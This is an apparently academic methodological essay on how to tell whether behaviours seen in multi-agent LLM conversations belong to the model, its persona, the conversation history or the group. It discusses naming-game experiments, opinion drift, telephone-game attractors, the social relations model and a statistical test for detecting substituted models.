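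A secondary measurement gives better evidence of dependence. Every five rounds, Zheng and colleagues asked the agents for their views on the budget and compared the words they used. Among agents that talked without having briefs, words overlapped more within groups than between them. Between rounds 5 and 30, this gap grew from 0.027 to 0.109 in Greenfield and from 0.019 to 0.061 in Riverton. In the solo runs it stayed flat or fell. The agents started identical and had the same task, so the growing difference between groups must have come from what happened within each one. The researchers note that some of it is shared vocabulary from the discussion. Still, it shows that knowing what one member of a group wrote helps predict what another will write, which is what dependence means. The personality questionnaire may be a poor way to detect it.

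The recommendation to count runs rather than agents still holds, even though the main argument for it fails. Agents in one run share a history, and the wording shows that this can make them more alike. A low correlation on one questionnaire doesn't make it safe to count agents separately, especially when the estimate is so imprecise. Hurlbert criticizes the same shortcut in ecology, where researchers pooled animals from two plots after finding no significant difference between the plots. Hurlbert also warns that a single contamination would affect every tank on a shared water supply, and a shared chat history poses a similar risk. Counting runs avoids the false findings that come from treating dependent agents as independent, though it loses some precision if the agents are in fact independent.

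The run is the right unit only for claims about one model in one scenario. The eight Greenfield runs with conversation are eight observations of how Qwen3-122B behaves in that scenario. For a claim about budget discussions in general, the unit is the scenario, and the study has only two, which differed in the direction of change. Compared with briefs alone, conversation raised extraversion and neuroticism in Greenfield but mainly lowered agreeableness and openness in Riverton.

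### What one long server can show

One clear case from a single server is enough to show that a behavior is possible, or to refute a claim that a model never does something. The Act I episode, for example, shows that Claude 3 Opus can help a bot that has lost coherence, provided that Opus really wrote the message. Such conclusions hold even if someone searched many logs for the most striking episode.

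We can't estimate how often a behavior occurs from reports selected that way. Suppose a behavior has a 2% chance of appearing on any given server. Among 50 servers, the chance that it appears on at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%. Only stories from servers where it appeared will circulate.

Even without any selection, observing one server gives almost no information about how common a behavior is. The 95% interval for the share of comparable servers on which the behavior would occur is 2.5% to 100% if it occurred on that server, and 0% to 97.5% if it didn't. If it occurred on none of twenty independent servers, the upper limit would fall to 17%. A longer log makes it easier to catch a behavior that the server is prone to, but the later messages still come from the same people and bots and are influenced by the same early chance events.

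An observer can still state a rate for the server itself. If 40% of its messages contain apologies, that figure has no margin of error because it is a complete count. Using it to predict what the same model would do in another channel introduces uncertainty.

One server can also provide good evidence about causes if the change is large enough. Hurlbert praises two ecological studies in which researchers cut down a forest at Hubbard Brook and fertilized whole lakes in Canada. Both demonstrated their effects convincingly without true repetitions or significance tests. Similarly, if a channel has used English for months and switches to French within minutes of a French-speaking bot's arrival, a significance test is unnecessary. Twenty years later, Hurlbert added that some experiments without repeated treatments do allow valid tests. On a Discord server, for instance, a researcher could pick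 100 moments at random and test at each one how deleting a particular earlier message changes the next reply. The average change would be a sound estimate of the message's direct effect in that channel, but it would not show whether the same message would matter anywhere else.

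## How to separate the model's contribution from the conversation's

Counting conversations instead of messages gives a realistic margin of error, but it doesn't explain why a behavior occurs. If Claude Opus comforts another bot in nine conversations out of ten, this may be because all ten contain a bot that asks for comfort. To find the cause, a researcher has to change either the model or the conversation history while keeping the other the same.

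The LessWrong post *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to "not get too comfortable" come from?* shows how the answer can shift as someone tries to separate the model's contribution from the conversation's. The writer set up a conversation between two instances of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first message was a single dot, and the system prompt said only that they were talking to another AI system and could discuss anything. Over seven messages, they drifted toward discussing being language models. Pairs of models often get stuck on this subject, as Claude Sonnet 4 and another company's model, Kimi K2, did in an earlier chat that ended in pages about cosmic humor. In the eighth message, however, the second speaker called the exchange "almost too comfortable" and proposed writing a story together, which they then did.

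The writer concluded that something in Sonnet 4.5's training must have caused this. One guess was training against flattery, and another was training to change tactics when stuck on a programming problem. Five kinds of test, listed here from weakest to strongest, can help check such a claim.

| Test | What stays the same | What changes | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question in a fresh context | model and question | the history is gone | what in the history mattered |
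| Draw the reply again from the same point | model and history | chance | whether the model or the history is responsible |
| Put another model in the same place | history | model | how the models compare on other histories |
| Rewrite the history | model | one feature of the history | whether other models react to that feature |
| Cross several models with several histories | the set of histories each model gets | model and history, independently | what happens as the new model writes more of the history |

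### Asking again

If a model names the same favorite programming language in a fresh context as it did in a long chat, the chat was not necessary for that answer. If the answer changes, something in the chat affected it, but the test doesn't show what it was or whether another model would have reacted the same way.

A fresh context can also change what the question means. Tian asked nine models a standard set of identifying questions and found that late in a conversation their answers began to refer to the conversation itself. This was one reason a detector trained on fresh contexts mistook genuine models for impostors in 35% to 100% of sessions. Asking a model directly what it is doesn't help. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash called itself ChatGPT in 64% of fresh conversations, and every substitute model claimed a false identity when the system prompt gave it one.

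A change of subject has no single question to repeat, so the closest equivalent is to restart the whole conversation. The LessWrong writer did this once, and the two Sonnets built a chain of words, then moved on to a fill-in-the-blank game. The writer thought this was probably the same tendency but found it hard to interpret.

Regenerating a reply from the same point is more precise because the history stays identical. The writer regenerated the eighth message twice, and both times the models told a story. The writer then regenerated it three more times with extended reasoning, the text a model produces before its reply, turned off. Two of these runs led to a story after a few more messages, and in the third the models talked about their own consciousness until they said goodbye. The writer inferred that reasoning amplifies the tendency to tell stories. Counting the original, all three runs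 with reasoning produced a story, as did two of the three without it. But even if reasoning had no effect, there would be a 50% chance that the single exception was a run without it. The delay is additional evidence, but it comes from only two runs.

These repetitions show that the change of subject was not a rare accident, but they can't establish that it came from Sonnet's training, because all six runs began with the same seven messages, which contained several cues for it. The second message listed "collaborative worldbuilding or storytelling" among possible activities, the third mentioned a world to build, and the sixth pointed out the other speaker's repetitive habits.

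### Another model in the same place

After a commenter suggested trying other models, the writer kept the first seven messages and had Kimi K2 write the eighth in place of the second Claude. (The thread calls the second Claude "Claude 2", which refers to speaking order, not the older model of that name.) Kimi changed course too. It wrote that any pattern becomes a cage, and that it would add some noise by making its next sentence exactly seven words long. It and Claude then played a series of word games until they were exchanging only palindromes. The writer now suspected that the earlier conversation was the cause, rather than the models.

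Further swaps made the picture less clear.

| Who continued after the seventh message | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.5 | 6 | a story in five of them |
| Kimi K2 with Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | Kimi changed course immediately |
| GPT-4o with Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | GPT-4o did not change course, but Sonnet proposed a new project in message 11 |
| Kimi K2 with Kimi K2 | 1 | the style changed, then settled into a loop of poetry |
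| GPT-4o with GPT-4o | 1 | no change of course |

The Kimi swap shows that models other than Sonnet 4.5 can change course at this point. It doesn't show that the history alone was enough, since GPT-4o received the same seven messages and carried on as before. It is also weak evidence of how often Kimi would change course. If Kimi and GPT-4o each had a 50% chance of doing so, exactly one of them would change course in half of all such comparisons. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 80% and 40% would have required about 23 replies from each model.

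Whether Kimi showed the same behavior is also debatable. Sonnet proposed a story about something other than the two speakers, while Kimi set a rule for its own next sentence. Both count as attempts to escape a rut under a broad definition, but only Sonnet's does under a narrow one. A researcher should choose the definition before reading the replies.

The main limitation is that Sonnet 4.5 wrote every message after the opening dot. The history Kimi reacted to may therefore have been typical of Sonnet. A useful next step would be to give Sonnet 4.5 the first seven messages of the old chat between Sonnet 4 and Kimi, to see whether it also breaks out of a conversation it did not write.

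A swap is harder to interpret when people take part, because they react to what the first model writes, and their reactions become part of the history too. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) avoids this by splitting each task into pieces, one per user message, so that the user's messages are identical whichever model is answering. A fixed message may not fit the reply before it, but this hardly mattered in Tian's handoffs. The effect was the same size with a simulated user who reacted to the replies, and that user's messages did not show whether a handoff had taken place.

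### Rewriting the history

If a swap suggests that the conversation history matters, editing the history can show which part matters. For example, Li and colleagues replaced individual replies, and Tian changed the style while keeping the content. For the Sonnet conversation, one could delete the early offers to tell a story and regenerate the eighth message many times, then delete the remarks about repetitive habits in a separate test. If the stories disappeared only when the offers were deleted, Sonnet would have been taking up an earlier suggestion rather than reacting to repetition.

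Edits often change more than the researcher intends. Deleting an offer leaves the next message responding to missing text. A model used for editing can also add its own style, as in Tian's failed style transfers, where the classifier attributed 38% of OLMo's edits to OLMo. A control edit of the same length that keeps the offer would show how much of the effect comes from editing alone. Even a well-controlled edit shows only how one model reacts, and Kimi might have changed course even without the offers.

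### Crossing models with histories

The most informative test is to have every model continue every conversation history. Suppose models A and B have each written one side of many conversations. A researcher stops the conversations at the same point, has both models continue all of them, and counts how many replies show some trait.

| | On A's history | On B's history |
|---|---|---|
| Model A replies | 80% | 30% |
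| Model B replies | 60% | 10% |

An ordinary log contains only the cases in which a model continues its own history. There A shows the trait in 80% of replies and B in 10%, so A appears to exceed B by 70 points. On the same history, however, A exceeds B by only 20 points. Changing from B's history to A's raises the rate of either model by 50. The apparent difference therefore consists of two parts:

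80 − 10 = (80 − 60) + (60 − 10) = 20 + 50

Here 20 points come from the model that writes the reply and 50 from the history it reads.

The numbers divide neatly here because the history affects both models equally, which may not be true in real data. Khraishi and colleagues, for example, used 200 passages, each with a series of questions, and had every model answer the last question after each model's stored answers to the earlier ones. The scores range from 0 to 1 and measure how well the last answer matches the correct one.

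| | On GPT-5 nano's history | On DeepSeek V3.2's history |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 answers | 0.730 | 0.774 |
| GPT-5 nano answers | 0.689 | 0.695 |

When each model continues its own conversations, DeepSeek scores 0.085 higher than nano. When both continue nano's conversations, DeepSeek's lead is 0.041, which leaves 0.044 attributable to the history. When both continue DeepSeek's, its lead is 0.079, which leaves 0.006. Both divisions are correct, so there is no single figure for the model's share. Averaging them gives 0.060 for the model and 0.025 for the history, but it hides the fact that DeepSeek did significantly worse after nano's answers while nano gained almost nothing from DeepSeek's.

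The formulas from earlier experiments have one term for the author of the history and one for the model that continues it. They describe how far a model moves from its own usual behavior, so the continuing model's term measures its susceptibility, not how much of the trait it brings to the conversation.

A crossed experiment also needs many histories from each model, because we learn little about A's and B's histories in general from extra replies to the same few transcripts.

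### When a model writes its own history

Like an old message, a model has a direct effect and a total effect. Model A helped write the history, so whether the 50 points from the history count as A's contribution depends on which effect we want to measure. Replacing A for one reply while keeping the history the same measures the direct effect, here 20 points. Using the other model from the start of the conversation measures the total effect, here 70 points.

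Someone replacing A with B mid-conversation needs the direct effect, since B's next reply will have a 60% chance of showing the trait instead of 80%. The total effect is the one to use when choosing between A and B for a new conversation. After a mid-conversation replacement, the gap will probably widen as B's replies accumulate. If B's rate rises in proportion to the share of the history that A wrote, it will be 35% when A wrote half of it and will approach 10% as A's share approaches zero.

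The total effect also depends on how much of the conversation the model writes. In a group chat, suppose that the model under study writes one-fifth of the messages, that the other speakers write the same messages in either case, and that the trait again depends proportionally on how much of the history A wrote. Putting A in B's place then changes one-fifth of the history, so the total effect is

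20 + 0.2 × 50 = 30 points

In a very crowded channel it would be close to 20. But if the other speakers imitate A, their messages change too, and the total effect can be much larger than you would expect from their share of the text.

Both of the LessWrong writer's conclusions could be right under this distinction. Sonnet 4.5 may have had little direct effect on the eighth message compared with Kimi, because Kimi also changed course when given the same history. Sonnet 4.5 could still have had a large total effect if it usually writes the kind of opening that leads to such a change. The single chat between Kimi and the older Sonnet 4 suggests this but can't establish it.

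### Actor, partner and pair

In a live conversation, unlike a stored history, the other speaker responds to what the model says. Psychologists face the same difficulty when they observe people interacting. *Links between observational measures of children’s emotion and reactive versus proactive aggression* gives the example of measuring how often a child gets angry on a playground. Some children provoke more anger than others, so the score depends partly on whom the child met. The researchers therefore observed each child one-on-one with every other child in a small group, usually of four.

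The standard way to analyze such data is the social relations model, which the psychologist David Kenny and Larry La Voie developed in the late 1970s. Kenny (2021) explains it with the question of how much Mary likes her little lamb. Part of the answer is how much Mary likes lambs in general, part is how much others like this lamb, and the rest is particular to Mary and the lamb. As an equation, which *Maximum likelihood estimation of a social relations structural equation model* gives with other letters, this is

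y_ij = μ + a_i + p_j + r_ij

Let y_ij be the share of bot i's messages to bot j that offer comfort, and μ the average over all pairs. The actor effect a_i is how much more or less i comforts its partners in general, and the partner effect p_j is how much more or less others comfort j. The pair effect r_ij (Kenny calls it the relationship effect) is what remains. Here are some invented figures:

| | Talking to Llama | Talking to Gemini | Average |
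|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Haiku | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Average | 50% | 20% | 35% |

Opus's rate of comforting others is 15 points above the overall average of 35% (the actor effect), and the rate at which Llama receives comfort is also 15 points above it (the partner effect). Adding both to the average gives 35 + 15 + 15 = 65%. Opus actually comforts Llama in 70% of its messages, so the pair effect is 5 points. An observer who had seen only Opus and Llama would know the 70% but not how much of it came from each effect. Someone who calls Opus the group's psychologist is claiming that the actor effect is large. If every model comforts Llama, the partner effect is large, and Opus may not be unusually comforting.

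Kenny notes that the statistical model can't be used if each person belongs to only one pair. It needs either a round robin, in which everyone meets everyone else, or a block design like the one in the table, in which each member of one group meets each member of the other. According to *ARRMA*, a paper on how people predict each other's behavior, a round robin needs at least four members. A round robin of six language models would take 15 pairings, and each pair should have several separate conversations, because otherwise a pair effect can't be distinguished from chance.

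The actor effect estimated from live conversations is closer to a total effect than to a direct one. If Opus is kind, its partner may confide in it, which gives Opus more occasions to be kind. The social relations model can detect such reciprocity as a correlation (for example, models that comfort others more also receive more comfort), but we can't tell from the correlation who started it. Having every model continue the same stored histories removes the partner's reaction and leaves the direct effect.

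*What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) cites Kenny's model as a reason to treat an agent's messages as dependent on its relation to a particular partner as well as on its role. But pair effects may be smaller among models than among people. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) compares people and language model agents in reference games, in which one player describes an image for the other to identify. The share of turns with overlapping wording rose from about 10% to over 30% within human pairs, and usually stayed near zero between people who had not played together. For agents, it was 95% to 100% whether or not they had played together.

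Agents in the shuffled pairs never met, yet they overlapped almost as much as the real pairs, which suggests that the overlap had a common cause. Without the shuffled pairs, it would have looked like strong mutual adaptation. But the values were so close to 100% that there was hardly any room for a pair effect to appear.

### Ranking a reply among others to the same history

Round robins and crossed experiments require planning. For a conversation that is already under way, Tian proposes a test called LINEUP, which checks whether a reply could have come from a particular reference model. Tian designed it to catch resellers that secretly switch models. It compares only replies to the same history, because fresh contexts had proved misleading.

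At each turn, the tester sends the history and the latest user message to the reference model m times, with the same settings. A scoring function then gives a number to the reply under test and to each of the m reference replies. The score might be a classifier's estimate of how typical a text is of the reference model. If no scores are tied, the result is

u = (number of reference replies with a lower score + V) / (m + 1)

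where V is a random number between 0 and 1. A small u means that the reply looks less typical of the reference model than that model's own replies to the same history.

If the reference model wrote the reply, only chance distinguishes it from the others, so it is equally likely to have any rank. With m = 4 there are five replies in all, and the tested one comes last 20% of the time. The random V spreads each rank evenly over one-fifth of the range, so a reply in last place gets a u between 0 and 0.2, the next gets one between 0.2 and 0.4, and so on. For any scoring function and any history, u is therefore uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. This means that rejecting the reply when u is at most 0.05 produces false alarms in 5% of cases.

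The same arithmetic limits how often the test can detect a substitute model from one turn. With m = 4, u is 0.05 or less only if the reply ranks last and V is 0.25 or less. Even if another model's reply ranked last every time, the test would reject it in only 25% of cases. With m reference replies, the maximum rejection rate is (m + 1) × 5%, so the test would need at least 19 reference replies to be able to catch every substitute from one turn.

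LINEUP instead combines several turns with a method from the statistician Ronald Fisher:

X = −2 × (ln u₁ + ln u₂ + … + ln u_k)

For four turns, X exceeds 15.5 in only 5% of cases if the model is genuine. If a substitute's reply ranked last on all four turns, X would exceed that threshold about 96% of the time. The turns share a history, which would normally call for a design effect. None is needed here because the tester draws new reference replies from the current history at every turn, so each u is uniform regardless of the earlier ones.

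Tian tested this on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, with four reference replies at each of four turns. The test used 80 genuine sessions for each model and 40 for each of six substitutions.

| Reference model | Model that actually replied | Sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | 6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | MiniMax M3 | 93% |
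| Sol | Sol | 5% |
| Sol | GPT-6 Luna | 97% |
| Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 97% |
| Sol | MiniMax M3 | 57% |

Overall, LINEUP flagged 5.6% of genuine sessions (95% interval 2.5% to 9.4%) and 81% of substitutions (76% to 85%). After one turn it had caught 25% of substitutions, as the limit predicts. It misses some substitutions partly because it reduces each reply to one number. A variant that compares whole embeddings caught every substitution after four turns and falsely flagged 5% of genuine sessions.

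The guarantee against false alarms holds only if the reference replies come from the same model with the same settings at about the same time. In an earlier run, Tian collected them two to four days late, and the test flagged 3 of 24 genuine Sonnet sessions. Tian blames the delay, since a company can change how it serves a model from day to day. But a test with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would flag three or more of 24 genuine sessions about 12% of the time, so the result may have been chance.

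The scoring function determines which differences the test can find. When Tian changed only the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's replies are, a score based on exact word probabilities flagged every session. The classifier's score rarely did, because the model had not changed. A researcher could also score a trait directly, such as how strongly each reply steers toward a new subject, and then rank Sonnet's eighth message among several that Kimi writes after the same seven messages. A graded rating would work better than a yes-or-no label, which would produce many ties for the test to break at random.

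LINEUP can detect only a direct effect, because every reply it compares follows the same history. In the example of models A and B, it would compare rates of 80% and 60%, or of 30% and 10%. It would not measure the 50 points that come from the history, even if A always steers its conversations toward the trait.

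## Whether a behavior belongs to the model, the persona or the conversation

Direct and total effects measure what changes when another model takes over, but they don't identify what the behavior belongs to. When Claude Opus comforts a failing bot, the comforting could be a trait of the model, of the character it presents or of the server. The distinction affects how researchers should test models, because if some behavior arises only in groups, a model that passes every test alone could still surprise people in a shared conversation.

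### A preference that single agents didn't show

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) reports such a case. Its agents play the naming game, a model of how a group settles on a shared word without anyone choosing it for them. Two of the 24 agents, chosen at random, play each round, and each picks a letter without knowing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent's prompt lists both players' choices in its last five games. It doesn't mention a wider group, so the agents have a reason to match their partner but not to seek agreement across the group.

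For all four models tested (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama), groups settled on a single letter. When the only letters were Q and M, no model had a significant preference with an empty memory, yet the groups came to favor one letter. Ashery and colleagues traced the source of this group preference for Llama 3.1 70B.

| Games in the agent's memory | Average chance of choosing M |
|---|---|
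| None | 50.8% |
| One | 48.7% |
| Two | 56.3% |

After a match, an agent nearly always repeated its letter, and after a first mismatch it nearly always switched, whichever letter it had played. After two mismatches, however, agents favored M. Those that had played M against Q and then Q against M went back to M in 84.8% of cases, while those that had played Q against M and then M against Q went back to Q in only 45.1%. From then on, agents met M more often, which gave them more successful games with M to remember. The agents were therefore unbiased only on average and only in their first two games.

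*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) extended the game to eleven pairs of words from a benchmark of social stereotypes. With two words and up to five remembered games, an agent can have 1,365 different memories. The researchers recorded a model's probability of choosing each word given each memory, then simulated groups whose agents chose words according to those probabilities. The simulations closely matched games between live models.

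Interaction sometimes strengthened a model's initial preference, but it could also create or reverse one. On its own, Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay", while groups of six or more Llama agents favored "gay". GPT-4o had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but "African" won 60% of runs with 3 agents, 72% with 10, 98% with 100 and practically all with 1,000. In a small group, a few early chance matches can decide the outcome. Chance matters less in a large group, so even a slight asymmetry in how agents respond to their memories can decide it.

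For very large groups, Flint and colleagues replaced the simulation with an equation:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

Here x_k is the share of agents with memory k, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i ends up with memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The first term counts agents leaving memory k and the second counts agents arriving at it. Every P_k(i, j) follows from the table of one model's choices, and the equation correctly predicts which word large groups settle on.

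This undercuts a claim by City St George's, the London university where Flint works. The university said in its announcement that a model may be aligned in isolation and still produce outcomes nobody chose in a group, and that "no amount of single-agent evaluation will reveal it". Asking a model for its first choice will not reveal such an outcome, but the study's own method was to question one model in 1,365 contexts and add the rules for who meets whom. This would be hard to do in practice for a Discord channel, which has far too many possible histories for anyone to list.

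### Shifts that questionnaires missed

In *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems*, Coppolillo, Manco and Aiello (2026) looked for hidden bias in ordinary discussion, which has a topic and arguments, unlike the naming game. They paired two agents running on the same model and gave both the same strong opinion, liberal or conservative, on a topic in US politics. The agents agreed from the start, so neither had a reason to change its position. The researchers ran 50 conversations of 20 messages each for nearly every combination of nine models, eight topics and two political sides, and a classifier rated the opinion in each message on a five-point scale.

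When the researchers asked agents directly whether they agreed with a statement of their assigned view, most models answered consistently. In conversation, all nine models showed shifts, mostly from conservative to liberal positions. When conservative agents running on Mixtral discussed climate change, 92% of the conversations contained a shift.

The comparison exaggerates the difference between the two tests because the score for direct questions is an average over ten answers, while the score for a conversation is the largest deviation in any message. Suppose that an agent completely reverses its assigned view in 5% of its responses in both tests, and that a complete reversal scores 4. The average over direct answers would be 0.05 × 4 = 0.2. The chance of at least one reversal in 20 messages is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%, so the conversation score would average about 2.6. The agent would seem about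 13 times as biased in conversation, even though its tendencies are the same in both settings.

The software also rewrote an agent's system prompt to match the opinion the classifier found in the agent's latest message. A single softened statement, or a classification error, could therefore become an instruction and lead to a larger shift later. When Coppolillo and colleagues reclassified the Mixtral conversations with another model, the share of conservative pairs that shifted hardly changed (93%). But the share of liberal pairs that shifted rose from 0% to 30%, so the measurement of smaller shifts depends heavily on which model is the classifier.

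Even if direct questions miss some real shifts, the group probably didn't cause the agents to shift. The first agent to change its opinion had read only messages from an agent that shared its original view. Shifts occurred in 96% of conversations among five agents and 86% among ten, so larger groups did not shift more often. Coppolillo and colleagues attribute the first shift to the model's own leaning. Running an agent alone would show whether it needs a partner to shift. *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models* reports a similar pull in pairs of agents, whose opinions typically moved toward a point specific to the topic, usually in the first round. Grok was an exception, and its two agents' opinions stayed about the same distance apart.

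### Small leanings in a chain of retellings

A tendency can be too weak to notice in one reply and still determine the result of a long chain of replies. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) tested this in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* with chains of 50 steps. The first model instance was told to rephrase, take inspiration from or continue a text written by a person. Each later step gave the previous output to a new instance of the same model with the same instruction. They used six models and 20 starting texts, and measured each version's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length.

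To find out where the chains were heading, they fitted a line:

final value = I + s × initial value

If s is between 0 and 1, repeating the process leads toward the value I/(1 − s), which they call an attractor. Its strength is 1 − s. Suppose each retelling closes 5% of the gap between a text's length and 500 characters. A text of 1,500 characters shrinks to 1,450 after one retelling, which few people would notice. After 50 retellings, only 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8% of the gap remains, so the text has about 577 characters and the attractor's strength is about 0.92.

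Perez and colleagues found stronger attractors for open-ended instructions than for rephrasing, and for toxicity than for the other properties. However, a single line doesn't fit every result. In chains of either Llama model, the positivity scores separated into two clusters, so different chains must have been moving toward different values.

Such chains can also reverse a comparison between models based on a single reply. When told to take inspiration from the text, Mistral 7B produced less toxic text than Llama 3 8B at the first step, but after nine steps Llama's text was much less toxic. *The Claude Bliss Attractor* suggests that two Claude instances drift into spiritual talk because such chains amplify a slight leaning.

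At each step, an instance received only the instruction and the latest text. The long-run result therefore came from applying one model's single-step behavior 50 times, and a researcher could in principle predict that result by testing the behavior on enough different texts. The experiments show that the result isn't visible in one reply, but they don't show that it isn't a property of the model.

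### Four answers and what they predict

There are at least four ways to attribute a behavior, and they lead to different expectations about what happens when someone changes one part of a conversation.

| The behavior belongs to | It should persist when | It should change when |
|---|---|---|
| the model, as its whole pattern of responses | a similar context comes up elsewhere | another model receives the same context |
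| the persona | another model takes over the persona | the same model presents a different persona |
| the group or conversation | similar members replace the present ones | the connections or the course of events change |
| the model, as a character that long group life reveals | the model joins many unrelated servers | another model takes its place on those servers |

### The model as a pattern of responses

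If a model's character is its whole pattern of responses across contexts, then a chat is a sample from that pattern. The best argument for this view is the naming game, where Flint and colleagues needed only the pairing rule and one model's responses to every possible memory to explain a preference that had seemed to belong to the group.

But this definition includes too much. Claude can write like a pirate in some contexts, and almost nobody would call Claude piratical. To summarize the pattern as a trait, someone has to decide how much each context counts:

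rate of behavior = Σ P(context) × P(behavior | context)

Suppose a model offers comfort in 70% of replies when another speaker is in distress and in 2% otherwise. On a server where half the contexts contain distress, it offers comfort in 36% of its replies. In everyday use, where perhaps 1% of contexts contain distress, it does so in 2.7%. Both figures correctly describe the same model. A shared channel also samples contexts very unevenly, since each context repeats most of the one before it.

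A fresh context is only one of the contexts in this sum, and it does not necessarily show the true model. It is a convenient baseline because researchers can reproduce it exactly and no other model has influenced it, but that does not make it typical. In the naming game, an agent's memory is empty only before its first choice, and by its third choice Llama 3.1 already favors M on average.

### The persona as the bearer

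Lopez argues in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* that the persona is the agent and the model is more like the material it runs on. For example, users carried spiral personas from ChatGPT to other companies' models. If a persona's name, beliefs and way of speaking survive a change of weights, it seems odd to attribute them to the weights. The persona selection account also gives some support to this view, since it explains much of a chat model's behavior by the character the model has come to present.

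However, Lopez also attributes the selection of the persona to the model, and an explanation based only on personas can't account for the fact that GPT-4o started the vast majority of the cases. The user also contributes. Some personas opposed the whole spiral theme, and Lopez thinks they were just mirroring the user's stance.

It is also uncertain how much detail moves with a persona. Some personas posted messages made of emojis and alchemical symbols, apparently meant partly to describe themselves compactly. Lopez gave one such message to several models without background and asked for a translation. Most translations shared a few vague themes, such as cycles and thoughts that should not be confined, but Claude Sonnet 4 found no meaning in the message. Lopez judged the fidelity "rather poor".

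A fair test would run several personas on several models and compare behavior that the personas' descriptions don't mention, such as how each persona treats a confused bot. If a pirate persona treats the bot the same way on Gemini as on Claude, the persona explains the behavior, but if it acts like every other persona on Gemini, the model explains it. The answer may well differ from one behavior to another.

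### The group as the bearer

Some properties, such as consensus, can belong only to a group. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, tested the further claim that the arrangement of a group can change what happens even if its members respond in exactly the same way. They took the tables of choices from the earlier study and changed who could meet whom in simulated groups of 1,000 to 100,000 agents.

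In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached consensus, the same word won most runs under every network arrangement. The other two were GPT-4o pairs. In one of them, "she" beat "he" in 95% of runs with 1,000 agents, and in every run with more, when any agent could meet any other. When each agent had only four fixed neighbors, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents and 100% with 100,000. Both arrangements used the same model with the same table of responses, so the network must have caused the reversal.

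Whether agents keep the same neighbors can also affect a group's behavior. Large groups of Llama agents never agreed on "young" or "old" when everyone could meet, but always did when each agent had four fixed neighbors. The agreement disappeared when each agent still had four neighbors but those neighbors constantly changed. This effect depends on who has met whom before, so knowing the agents' individual traits would not be enough to predict it.

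An agent's influence also depended on its position. Passaro and colleagues added agents that always used the losing word and measured what share of the population they had to make up to overturn an established convention. In a network with a few highly connected agents, the median was 3% when the stubborn agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when their positions were random and 35% when they had the fewest connections. The stubborn agents behaved identically in all three cases, but someone who observed only the network's center could easily have described them as unusually persuasive.

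Still, in 40 of 42 cases the model and the word pair predicted the winner without any information about the network. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) treats a convention as a norm only if the same conditions could have produced a different one, and large groups in the naming game always settle on the same word if they settle at all. By that standard, a small group's outcome gives some information about the group's history, while a large group's outcome mostly reflects how the model responds. The paper also notes that rewards for matching are known to produce conventions. Bots on Discord earn no points for agreeing, so we can't infer from the naming game how often they would form conventions there.

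Someone could test the group explanation on a real server. If the server itself calms its bots down, new bots running on other models should calm down there too, and the old bots should become less calm when they move elsewhere.

### What long group life might reveal

Janus defends Act I on the ground that models reveal their character in a group. People on the server chat about their lives, work on projects and fix software, and the models are part of this. In Janus's view, this setting tests models in ways closer to the complexity of the world, and shows which of them have emotional intelligence, which notice nonsense, which become unstable and which cling to the assistant role when nobody expects it of them. Janus also says that the main object of study is the whole ecosystem, so this defense partly overlaps with the view that the behavior belongs to the group.

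Its best argument is that important situations can be rare. Suppose one message in 1,000 puts a model in a situation where an unusual trait would show. A test of 50 typical questions will miss that situation 95% of the time, while a channel with 5,000 messages will include it more than 99% of the time. Test writers may also never think of it. Few would have included a question about what a model does when a simulated scientist asks it to restore another bot's coherence.

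A long conversation can produce a trait as well as reveal one. If a model offers comfort once by chance, its conversation history then contains an example of that behavior, and other participants may ask for more. Some critics add that people in these chats often use leading prompts. Someone who sees only the server may be unable to tell whether a trait came from the model or developed there.

Comparing many unrelated servers would separate these explanations. Suppose that 20 servers with different people, prompts and histories each include both Opus and Gemini, and that raters who don't know the models' names find Opus more comforting on 18 of them. If chance decided which bot took the comforting role on each server, a split this uneven would occur only about four times in 10,000. Such a result would strongly support Janus. A single server provides only one of these comparisons, however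 long it runs. The servers must also be strictly unrelated, because members who have already heard that Opus is the one to call when a bot breaks down will give it more chances to help.

A second experiment would test whether a long history is necessary. A researcher could write a short conversation in which another bot loses coherence and give Opus many variations of it. If Opus steps in as often as it does on the servers, the earlier tests missed the trait because they left out this situation, not because they were short. If Opus steps in only after weeks of shared history, the history either brings out an existing trait that short tests can't reach or creates the behavior. Researchers would then need the comparison across servers to distinguish between these two explanations.

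### Traits and situations in people

Personality psychologists have had much the same dispute about people. In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel argued that broad traits predict behavior poorly. A person's behavior in one situation typically correlated at no more than about 0.3 with a measure of the trait or with behavior in another situation. Someone who is honest about money may cheat on a test. Defenders of traits replied that single situations are too noisy and that averages are much more stable. If behavior in any two situations correlates at 0.3, the average over ten situations correlates with the average over ten others at

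(10 × 0.3) / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 0.81

This reply supports Janus's wish for varied settings, but the ten situations have to be separate, because ten episodes from one channel would share a history and could agree for that reason.

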